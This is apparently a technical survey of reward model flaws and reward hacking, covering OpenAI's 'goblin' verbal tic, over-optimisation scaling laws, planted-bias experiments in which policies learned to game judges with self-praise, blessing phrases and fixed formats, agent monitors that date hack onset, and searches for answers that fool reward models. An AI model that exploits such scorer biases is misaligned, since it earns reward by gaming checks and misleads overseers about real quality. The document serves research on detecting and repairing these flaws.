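According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its publicly released models also picked up a habit of this kind, using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. These figures cover ordinary chat answers of all kinds, not only long ones, and a single "little goblin" in an answer was harmless.

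OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics because users complained that it was overfamiliar, not because a test had failed. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Their frequency didn't look alarming at that stage. The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that it was concentrated in the optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

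OpenAI then compared training outputs with and without the creature words for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with the words. If the words had no effect on the scores, this would have happened in about half of the datasets. Comparing outputs for the same prompt can therefore show what caused a habit, once someone has noticed it and knows which word to look for. The account doesn't say how much higher the scores were, but as the space stories show, a small difference could have been enough.

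The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Reusing the model's outputs probably spread the habit further. Developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples in later training. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next round of training teaches the model to use the word even when no reward favours it. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

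OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them to the model's instructions for Codex, its coding tool. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice and made an exception only where a creature was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

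This is a company's account of its own product, and it doesn't include an experiment that separates direct spread from spread through reused data. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied direct spread in two small open models. They trained copies of each model on answers that always contained the word "goblin", each copy under a different system prompt (the standing instructions that set a model's role). Then they measured

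narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

If a model mentions goblins in 95% of answers under its training prompt and 30% under other prompts, the habit's narrowness is 65 percentage points. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but spread less with some other training prompts.

To explain this, Zhao, Wu and colleagues compared the model's internal state under each prompt with its state under no special instructions. Across goblins and three other behaviours, habits tended to spread less widely when the prompt moved the model further from its default state, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. Habits also spread further if the model had earlier been through other training without a system prompt. The study trained the goblin habit with example answers rather than a reward,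 so it supports the idea that a habit can spread from one personality to others but doesn't show how much this happened in ChatGPT.

### Measuring a habit

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, propose two rates for any phrase or pattern:

- incidence = answers that contain the pattern / all answers
- unwarranted incidence = answers in which at least one use is unnecessary or inappropriate / all answers

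If 300 of 1,000 answers contain a stock reassurance and 240 of those 300 didn't need it, the reassurance appears in 30% of all answers and is unnecessary in 24%. A program can count how often the phrase appears, but someone has to read the answers in context to judge whether it was needed. Longer answers have more room for any phrase, so a comparison should also report length. Wu, Li and colleagues advise looking for patterns in one sample and measuring them in another, because among thousands of words, some will look overused in the first sample by chance.

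Incidence alone doesn't show what rate is normal. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, compared 2,000 pieces of creative writing from a model with human writing. For each word or phrase p, they calculated

ρ(p) = frequency in the model's texts / frequency in human texts

Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as human text did, and the words "heart hammered ribs" 1,192 times as often. These ratios are huge partly because people rarely use these words. If people used "Elara" once in 100 million words, the model would use it about once in 1,200 words. Constructions of the form "It's not X, it's Y" were only 6.3 times as common in some models as in human text, but readers may notice them more because they suit any subject. The ratio is useful for finding candidate habits, but how often they appear is a better guide to how much they matter.

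Word counts also miss habits of grammar. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) cites earlier research which found that models often reuse the same sequences of parts of speech. "A broken clock, a silent room" and "a stubborn hope, a distant light" share only the word "a", but both repeat the sequence article, adjective, noun.

Another approach compares the meaning of whole answers, but it is easy to choose the wrong baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that answers to open-ended requests are strikingly similar, both within one language model and between models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier paper used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that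 much of the reported similarity came from answering the same prompt, although some remained.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, separate variety within a prompt from differences between prompts. If X is the prompt and Z is the text, then

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the total variety of the texts, H(Z | X) is the variety among texts for the same prompt, and I(X; Z) is the part of the total that depends on the prompt. Suppose a policy has four openings and picks one at random for every prompt. The total variety is 2 bits, all of it among texts for the same prompt, and I(X; Z) is zero. If each of four equally common prompts instead always gets its own opening, the total is still 2 bits, but all of it depends on the prompt. Someone who compared only answers to one prompt would call the first policy varied and the second repetitive, even though the first policy's openings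 are unrelated to what the user asked.

Wang, Gui and colleagues call the first pattern template collapse. To detect it, they compute how probable the policy finds each text under every prompt in the batch, then count how often the true prompt gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, complete collapse would give a rate of 1 in 64, or 1.56%. In the reasoning of models that carry out tasks in several steps, a measure of how much the text depends on the prompt correlated with final performance at +0.39, while the usual measures of variety had slightly negative correlations.

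The test is suited to detecting a policy that ignores its prompts altogether. It would probably miss the "galactic" habit, because a story about a galactic sheep still matches the prompt about a sheep. Finding a single shared feature requires counting words and patterns across prompts, or reading many outputs together.

Once a developer has a list of overused phrases, training can remove most of them, but some methods lower writing quality more than others. Paech and colleagues cut a text off just before an unwanted phrase and train the model to prefer several alternatives to the phrase's first token. For the name "Elara", the alternatives might be Nadia, Freya and Isolde. Direct preference optimization (DPO), applied to the same material, raises the probability of only one alternative per example. With lists of 2,000 to 8,000 phrases, their method removed 83% to 92% of the unwanted uses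 and kept writing quality within 1% of the original, according to an AI judge. DPO removed 80% to 82% and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points out of 100.

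## Finding flaws that nobody has listed

Most repairs, including OpenAI's check for goblins, begin with a flaw that someone has already noticed. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, corrects five style biases, including length and exclamation marks, that earlier work or its own experiments had revealed. A developer can look for unlisted flaws by training a policy against the scorer and watching what the policy learns, searching for texts that the scorer gets wrong, or examining the numbers inside the scorer.

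### Optimising until quality falls

Training against the scorer requires a policy and an independent measure of quality, so that any drift between score and quality shows.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this drift in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

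They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which compares the trained policy with the starting model. It is the average, over the policy's texts, of log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model), and it is zero before training. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

This gives 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

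- best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / (2β), and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n would peak at a gain of 1.25 with about 1,400 answers per prompt, and the gain would fall to 1.16 with 60,000 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training pairs led to better gold scores. Penalising KL divergence worked much like stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

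As Gao and colleagues point out, simple random noise in the small model's score can't explain the decline. If the score were true quality plus random, bell-shaped noise with the same variance as quality, each extra point of score would bring half a point of quality on average. Quality would then rise more slowly than the score but would never fall. One possible cause of the decline is a feature that the reward model systematically overrates, but the curve doesn't show which feature.

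*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the over-optimisation curve found in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length bias, the best-known flaw, can't have been the only one.

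More training pairs delay the decline, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved for a simplified model of the problem that the gain in true quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true quality, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. They tested the rougher form √min(log M, K) with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. By that form, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on quality by only about 25%.

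Like the self-internalization gap, such curves can help a developer decide when to stop optimising, but they don't show what the flaw is. They also can't reveal flaws that the gold measure misses.

### CHERRL: a hack with a known beginning

In ordinary training nobody knows exactly when hacking started or which bias caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues built CHERRL, the environment in which they planted the self-praise bonus, to make both known. One judge gives each answer a clean rubric score. A second judge checks only for the planted feature, and the training score is

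clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained with GRPO on either VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, or HealthBench. Each run had one planted feature, which was either particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a fixed three-part format. The policy learned the hack in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench, which the researchers suspect were too rare in those tasks for the policy to come across in time.

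They date the onset of hacking to the first step that meets two conditions, after smoothing both measures over five steps:

- The average training score exceeds the average clean score by a set threshold of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12. Since the bonus is 0.5, this means that 16% to 24% of all outputs earn it.
- Among outputs with a training score of at least 0.99, a set share (15%, 20%, 25% or 30%) shows the feature, according to a fixed text-matching rule.

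The thresholds form 12 combinations. The reference onset is the step that most of them give, and the earliest and latest steps form a range. Neither condition requires the clean score to fall, so the onset marks when the shortcut spreads, which may not be when the damage starts.

The next table lists the six runs. Its last column gives the date estimated by an AI agent that read the training logs.

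| Data | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
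| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |

The odds ratio measures how the feature is associated with success at the real task during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. An answer counts as a success if its clean score is above 0.5. Suppose 10 of 100 successes and 17 of 100 failures contain self-praise. The odds of self-praise are 10/90 among successes and 17/83 among failures, so the odds ratio is (10/90) / (17/83), or about 0.54. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common among failures.

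When a feature correlates with success, both the clean score and the bonus reinforce it, so it should spread sooner. Within each dataset, features with higher ratios always took hold sooner. Across the two datasets, though, the feature with the highest ratio took hold later than two others. The pattern held when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0, but six runs is a small sample.

If the explanation is right, padding that accompanies thorough answers should spread early, while a flaw typical of weak answers can stay rare for hundreds of steps. A trial run of 200 steps would have exposed only three of the six hacks. It would have missed self-praise, which started last and did the most harm on both datasets. On HealthBench, the policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, compared with 43.2 for the one that learned blessing phrases and 36.1 for the one that learned self-praise.

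Once a hack had begun, it usually spread fast, with its frequency rising by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The three-part format was the exception, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring outputs, whatever the size of the bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspected that Qwen3-4B found the format hard to produce, so they directly asked the untrained model for each feature 300 times. It produced the words every time, the blessings in 98.7% of trials and the self-praise in 95%, but the format in only 66%. A more capable policy might exploit such a bias much faster, so slow spread in a small model is weak evidence that the spread would be slow in a larger one.

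### Dating the onset from training logs

The agent in the table was given only what a developer would normally have, which was the step, prompt, output, training score and rubric. It could not see the clean score. It compared early outputs with late ones, guessed at a shortcut, wrote code to count how often the shortcut appeared, and narrowed down the range of steps where the count began to rise.

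With Qwen3.5-plus as its language model, its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that came from an 82-step error on the three-part format, which still fell within the range because the hack emerged so gradually. Four of the six estimates were within their ranges, and the other two missed by five and six steps.

Claude Code, a general coding agent, also raised an alarm in every run but estimated the onsets less accurately. Using the same Qwen model, it was off by 33 steps on average, so the specialised procedure probably helped. In one self-praise run, it estimated the onset to within 12 steps but identified the problem as a structured format, which would have led a developer to investigate the wrong flaw.

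A simpler monitor read three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. It raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and showing it the training score didn't help. A single self-praising answer can look harmless, as can a single "Okay", but the change over time reveals the problem.

Each of the six runs contained exactly one planted hack, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or whether it could tell several hacks apart. Some of its tools check for the signatures of known shortcuts. It can write its own code to look for others, but the planted features were fairly conspicuous, unlike an invented statistic that differs in every report and so leaves no repeated phrase to count.

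### Searching for answers that score wrongly

A developer can search for a reward model's weaknesses directly instead of waiting for a policy to find them. REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), uses the reward model to guide the search for its own errors. It starts with contrastive pairs and a reward model trained on them, then produces good answers that the model scores too low and bad answers that it scores too high.

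To write a good answer with a low score, REFORM uses a policy trained to write the kind of answer that people preferred. At each step the policy proposes its most probable next tokens. The reward model scores the unfinished text with each of them added, and the program picks the token with the lowest value of

r(text so far + token) − α × log π(token)

where π is the policy's probability for the token and α sets how much fluency counts. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would favour improbable tokens unless α is negative.) Suppose three tokens would bring the score to 1.2, 0.4 and 0.3, their probabilities are 50%, 30% and 1%, and α is 0.2. The values are 1.34, 0.64 and 1.22, so the program picks the second token. The third would lower the score slightly more but would make the text odd.

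To find bad answers that score high, the method swaps the labels in the training pairs, trains a policy to write the kind of answers people rejected, and picks tokens that raise the reward model's score. A new answer counts as a failure of the reward model only if it is good but scores below the original rejected answer, or is bad but scores above the original chosen answer.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two public collections of answer pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked that the new answers were still good or bad as intended. REFORM found good answers with low scores more effectively than either random edits or a language model told which attributes to vary. It had no clear advantage in finding bad answers with high scores.

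REFORM repairs the reward model by adding the failures to its training data with the correct labels. It takes the 5% of pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier research had found to be especially influential, and writes variants of both answers. The reward model ranks these variants incorrectly, so they produce large updates, while the original pairs now produce only tiny ones. One training set grew by 10%, from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. Two variants per selected pair would give this total if the filter rejected none, so the published figure may be a maximum.

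The researchers then altered test answers by padding them, repeating harmful phrases, misspelling harmful words or putting those words in capitals. The retrained reward models lost less accuracy on average than ordinary ones, although capitals were a slight exception. They also did better than RRM, which used eight times as many pairs as the original collection. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% in one collection and from 68.8% to 67.0% in the other. Each collection had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to three and nine pairs, well within chance. Policies trained or selected with the retrained reward models were about as good as before, and slightly less harmful according to Gemini.

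Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that REFORM finds examples of failure but not the reasons for them, and that it can't generate every possible failure. The method also assumes that whatever the good policy writes is good, which is a problem for long reports. If that policy makes up a date and the reward model correctly gives the answer a low score, REFORM can treat the score as a failure and train the reward model to accept the made-up date. Gemini and GPT-4 checked answers in the experiments, but the repair used REFORM's output directly. The search would also take about 67,000 calls to the reward model for a 5,000-word report, with ten candidates per token.

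An unrestricted search can produce text that isn't ordinary language. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows that leading reward models can score meaningless strings above good answers.

### Having a model name the bias

Some researchers search for a description of the flaw as well as examples. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model propose a bias in plain words and then refine it over several rounds. The method recovered known biases and found new ones in Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, which often favoured answers with redundant spacing or hallucinated content. The paper also gives evidence that this refinement works better than generating many proposals at once and keeping the best.

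The preference for hallucinated content matters most for long reports, because it suggests that a reward model can give higher scores to invented content as well as fail to detect it. A developer who knows about this preference can build matched pairs to test for it, whereas a falling gold score would not have shown what to test.

*BiasScope* (2026) automates a similar search for judges, starting from a list of seven known biases. It checks whether a suspected bias causes errors on JudgeBench, a benchmark of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming questions with objectively correct labels. Using these labels guards against mistaking a reasonable preference for a bias, but it also limits the check to questions with a right answer, which excludes requests for a report that could be accurate but tedious.

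*RewardExplainer* (2026) searched 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model and identified six suspected mechanisms of reward hacking. Fine-tuning on data built from these mechanisms improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks and largely preserved their general accuracy. The comparison included training on the same amount of ordinary preference data, so extra training alone does not explain the gains.

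With a sample of 50, however, a flaw that occurs in 1% of pairs would be absent 60% of the time. Even when the flaw is present, the language model has to recognise it. If both reports in a pair omit an essential caveat, nothing in either text draws attention to the omission.

### Looking inside the reward model

Fein, Lamparth and their co-authors examined the internal numbers of five reward models. Three came from the Skywork V2 family and one from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa. The method needs two sets of texts that differ in a suspected flaw, such as long and short correct solutions to the same problems. For each text, Fein and colleagues take the list of numbers h at the last token. They average the lists over each set, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, which they remove from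 every new text:

h′ = h − α × (p·h) × p

The reward model's last layer then scores h′ instead of h. When α = 1, this is algebraically the same as removing p from that layer's weights, as BiasReducer does, so the two methods differ mainly in how they find the direction.

| Bias | What the reward models did | Effect of removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | DeBERTa favoured long answers, several newer models short ones | Much smaller bias |
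| Uncertainty | All preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one | Smaller bias in all five |
| Position | All favoured some places in a list of options | Smaller bias in three |
| Sycophancy | Agreed with a user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases | No gain without losing helpful agreement |
| Model style | Scores varied with closeness to particular models' styles | Classed as resistant |

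The length test compared wrong solutions with correct ones that averaged either 171 or 477 words. A sound reward model should prefer the correct solution equally often at both lengths. Several newer models did worse when the correct solution was long, too often preferring a short wrong one. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove a bias toward long answers, which apparently left them with a bias toward short ones. A test that checked only for a bias toward long answers would have missed this.

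Removing the length direction also helped in best-of-64 selection. On everyday requests, the average strength of the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-corrected win rate rose for four of the five models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The uncertainty result is more worrying for reports. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average, so training on such scores would make a policy less likely to express doubt. But stated confidence can also be informative. Fein and colleagues measured how well the confidence label that each reward model preferred (low, medium or high) matched whether the model got the answer right. Completely removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35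 to 0.13 for another. Partial removal (α = 0.5) preserved the second model's correlation.

The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. The reward models still often gave higher scores to responses that agreed with a user who was wrong. Removing one direction reduced this, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right. The preference for certain models' styles was weaker. It explained about 1% of the variation in the ranking of scores on average, and 4% to 16% for some pairings of reward model and style. It may still matter when a policy comes from a favoured model family, because the policy can score higher for its style.

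Most of these tests used short questions with checkable answers. A direction taken at the last token may also carry little information about a flaw on page six, since the probes for story coherence did worst at the end of the text. And someone has to suspect the flaw before collecting the two sets of texts.

### Features without a prior guess

Sparse autoencoders partly remove that requirement. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active for any one text. Many entries match a single recognisable idea. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), the reward model computes its score from such a list. GPT-4o reads the texts that activate each entry and describes what they have in common, and the researchers check whether the entry goes with or against human preferences. One entry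 responds to structured calculation and programming, and another responds to questions of privacy and respect.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* applies the idea to the preference pairs, before anyone trains a reward model on them. It finds features that differ between the two answers in a pair and checks which ones predict people's choices. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. For AI judges, *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* reports that sparse autoencoders produced substantially more readable features than the other methods it compared.

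This method needs few resources to detect a preference for headings or direct answers in a dataset. It misses flaws that both answers share because they don't appear among the differences, and a reward model can't learn about them from those pairs for the same reason. A feature also needs enough examples to get its own entry, and GPT-4o can describe it only if the texts share something it can name.

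Suppose a scorer gives a report the same score whether or not it mentions the main weakness of its evidence. Optimising a policy against the scorer won't expose this flaw if the policy keeps mentioning the weakness, because optimisation reveals only flaws that affect the outputs the policy produces. A model used to search for biases may never propose this one, and a probe can't detect it until someone has collected reports that mention the weakness and reports that don't. All three methods could miss the flaw until a later policy stops mentioning the weakness.

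## Building an evaluation that exposes missed flaws

A planted-flaw test can check whether a scorer notices when a report omits the main weakness of its evidence. The developer makes two copies of each of several sound reports, deletes the sentence about the weakness from one and an equally long but dispensable sentence from the other, and sees which copy scores higher. Most of the work goes into making the copies well and counting the results fairly.

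### Choosing the flaw

The flaw that a scorer misses most often isn't always the most urgent one to test. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small policy on mathematics problems against AI judges that knew the right answers. Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone bracket, and how often the policy produced each kind. They combined the two:

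exposure = rollouts per step × share of rollouts with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the flaw with the highest exposure spread first. The flaw that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six of them.

Suppose a scorer overlooks 90% of false dates and 60% of missing caveats, and the policy gets a date wrong in 1% of reports but leaves out a needed caveat in 5%. With 256 rollouts per step, the scorer overlooks on average 2.3 false dates and 7.7 missing caveats per step, so the developer should test for missing caveats first.

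This is only a rough guide for reports. Lyu and colleagues had to teach the policy the worthless answers beforehand because it almost never produced them on its own. An accepted answer then earned the full reward. By contrast, a scorer that ignores a missing caveat gives no extra reward for leaving it out, so the omission spreads only if it accompanies something that raises the score. Some rare flaws, such as a wrong dose in a medical report, are worth testing for because of the harm they can do.

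### Making the pairs

1. Collect sound long texts, and have someone who knows the subject check them, above all the passages to be edited.
2. Make a flawed copy of each with one small edit.
3. Make a harmless copy with a similar edit in the same place that changes nothing of importance.
4. Have people confirm that the flawed copy contains the flaw, that the harmless copy does not, and that neither edit created another problem.

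A language model can write the edits, but it may struggle with a very long document. To plant general errors, He and colleagues split their financial documents into chapters and worked on one chapter at a time. To create contradictions, they joined passages that shared figures or terms, sometimes the first and last paragraphs, so that the model could make two distant passages conflict.

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in research reports and in records of how AI agents had researched them. Two people with graduate-level expertise checked every pair of original and flawed texts and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Because only the flawed text had been edited, a judge might sometimes have succeeded by noticing a clumsy rewrite. An evaluation can remove that cue by replacing the original with a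 copy that has been edited without adding a flaw.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, found a way to get errors that read more naturally. They changed one fact in a set of source passages, for example turning a 48% rise in basketball attendance into 35%, and had a language model answer a question from the altered passages. The model then stated the error in its own words, and judges compared its answer with the original passages. An altered set had to pass five checks:

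- The new value is of the same type as the old one.
- A faithful answer to the question would change.
- All the rewritten passages support the new claim.
- No trace of the old value remains.
- The original passages contradict the new claim.

Of 300 sets, 275 passed, but only about half of the answers simply repeated the altered fact. In other answers, the models refused, gave both values or avoided the subject. Someone therefore has to check which answers contain the error. The judges flagged 85% of the answers that repeated it and 67% of those that gave both values.

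Selvam and Ghosh also reviewed 25 flagged answers that were false alarms according to their labels. In 22 of them, the judge had found a different, real error. Two others were labelling mistakes and one was unclear. None was confirmed as a false alarm, though with only 25 cases, the true share of false alarms among such answers could be as high as about 12%. Texts labelled sound often contain errors that nobody planted, so people should read a sample of apparent false alarms before counting them against a scorer.

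### Dose, position and length

An evaluation should vary the number of flaws in each text. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) compared the number of significant errors that AI judges reported with the number that experts found. Most judges reported too many when there were fewer than six and too few when there were more. A judge that reported six errors in every text would produce the same pattern, so a test in which every text has the same number of flaws can't show whether a judge responds to errors at all. When the researchers planted errors, the judges found most false findings but undercounted missing findings when a report lacked more than one.

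The developer can vary length without changing the flaw by starting with an 8,000-word report and removing whole sections that the rest doesn't depend on, to make 4,000-word and 2,000-word versions with the same edited passage. Varying the flaw's position is harder, because a caveat belongs near the claim it qualifies. Instead of moving the passage, it's usually better to choose reports whose caveats already fall near the beginning, middle or end, and to use enough reports that differences between them average out.

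Three lengths, three positions and two doses make 18 combinations, or cells. Each needs its own result.

### Counting ties

Suppose a judge scores 200 pairs in one cell. The harmless copy gets the higher score in 90, the flawed copy in 30, and 80 are ties. The detection rate is 45% if ties count as failures, 65% if each counts as half, and 75% if they are left out. The 45% rate is the most relevant for training, because a tie does not train the policy to avoid the flaw. The 75% rate is better for checking whether the judge can detect the flaw at all, and it should be compared with the 50% that guessing would give. Publishing all three counts lets readers calculate any of these rates.

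Wang, He and colleagues counted ties as failures. Qwen3-32B detected none of the 140 flaws in agents' reasoning when it scored each whole record separately. Guessing would have caught about half, so the model must have given most pairs the same score. The best judge detected 47.5% of the flaws in reports, but this figure shouldn't be compared with 50% because ties counted as failures there too.

A judge that compares texts side by side should see each pair in both orders, and a pair should count as correct only if both verdicts are right. A judge that guesses at random then scores 25% on average, and one that always picks the first text scores zero.

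### Counting false alarms

*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, counts a planted defect as caught only if the judge flags the altered step and passes the original step. The study planted 60 conceptual defects, such as a misstated rule, that changed no digits. Its four judges labelled at most about a third of these as conceptual errors.

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, offer an open-source tool that generates both kinds of edit. One test rewrites an answer so that the correct verdict flips. Others change only the layout, the wording or the length, which should leave the verdict alone. For records of AI agents at work, the tool plants violations in some and corrects others. On 16 records of each kind, two judges had the same accuracy of 81%:

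| Judge | Violations missed | Sound records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

A developer who wants to catch violations would prefer Gemini, although it raises more false alarms. Step 4 of the procedure is necessary because people had to edit 14 of the 16 records with planted violations before the test could use them.

The tool also submits exact duplicates as a baseline. On student essays marked from 1 to 6, the four judges gave the expected score in 37.5% of cases with duplicates, 35% to 53% after a change of layout, and 60% after a paraphrase. Inconsistency in scoring identical text could therefore explain much of the apparent effect of layout, which Dev and colleagues conclude disturbs judges more than wording does. Most of these tests used ten samples, and 6 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate from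 26% to 88%.

Reward models need a different check because they almost never give tied scores or flag anything. If the developer compares the harmless copy with the original, each should score higher about half the time. If the original scores higher clearly more often, the reward model is penalizing the edit itself, which may account for part of its apparent ability to detect the flaw.

### Keeping the cells apart

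A single overall accuracy score can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, planted four types of error in short answers and reported accuracy separately for each type. The table shows some results for 139 hard pairs.

| Judge | All pairs | Invented facts | Omitted qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3% | 80.8% | 36.7% |
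| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1% | 76.9% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 42.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 26.9% | 51.7% |

Sonnet had the highest overall accuracy but usually preferred the answer that left out a qualification. Only 30 pairs tested omissions, so the order of the judges in the last column is uncertain. The table still shows that a developer worried about missing caveats shouldn't choose a judge by the first column.

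Selecting hard pairs can also distort the result. On another set, made up of pairs that at least one of the tested judges had got wrong, Haiku beat Sonnet on omissions by 11 points. The lead disappeared on the 139 pairs in the table, which Li, Liu and colleagues built without using the judges' errors.

*BabelJudge* shows how a composite score can hide the flaw under test. This tool damages reference answers with fixed rules, so no language model has to write the flaws. It cuts off the last 30% or 60% of the sentences, shuffles sentences, alters numbers, deletes names or pads the answer with repeated sentences. It then combines the judge's accuracy with its consistency when the two answers swap places:

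reliability = (0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × consistency) × position penalty × padding penalty

In a test of one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Language | Accuracy | Consistency | Preferred the padded answer | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25% | 0.714 |
| Arabic | 77% | 64% | 17.5% | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 66% | 48% | 17.5% | 0.550 |

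Hindi has the best reliability score even though the judge preferred padded answers most often in that language. The padding penalty applies only above 50%, so a judge that preferred the padded answer 49% of the time would not be penalized. The accuracy column also combines all five kinds of damage. With only ten reference answers per language, the differences in padding could be due to chance. Cutting 30% of an answer is also a much larger change than removing one caveat, so a good result wouldn't show that a judge can find a subtle omission in a long report.

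### How many pairs

If a scorer's true detection rate is p, the number of pairs needed to tell it from guessing is about

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it would detect a real difference of this size in 80% of repetitions. For p = 0.6, the formula gives ((0.98 + 0.41) / 0.1)², which rounds up to 194 pairs.

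| True detection rate | Pairs per cell |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 75% | 29 |

With 100 pairs per cell, as in the planted-error test by Huang and colleagues, the developer has only about a one in two chance of distinguishing a 60% detection rate from 50%. To show that detection falls from 70% in short reports to 60% in long ones, the developer needs more pairs, about 356 per cell, although using the same reports at both lengths can reduce this number.

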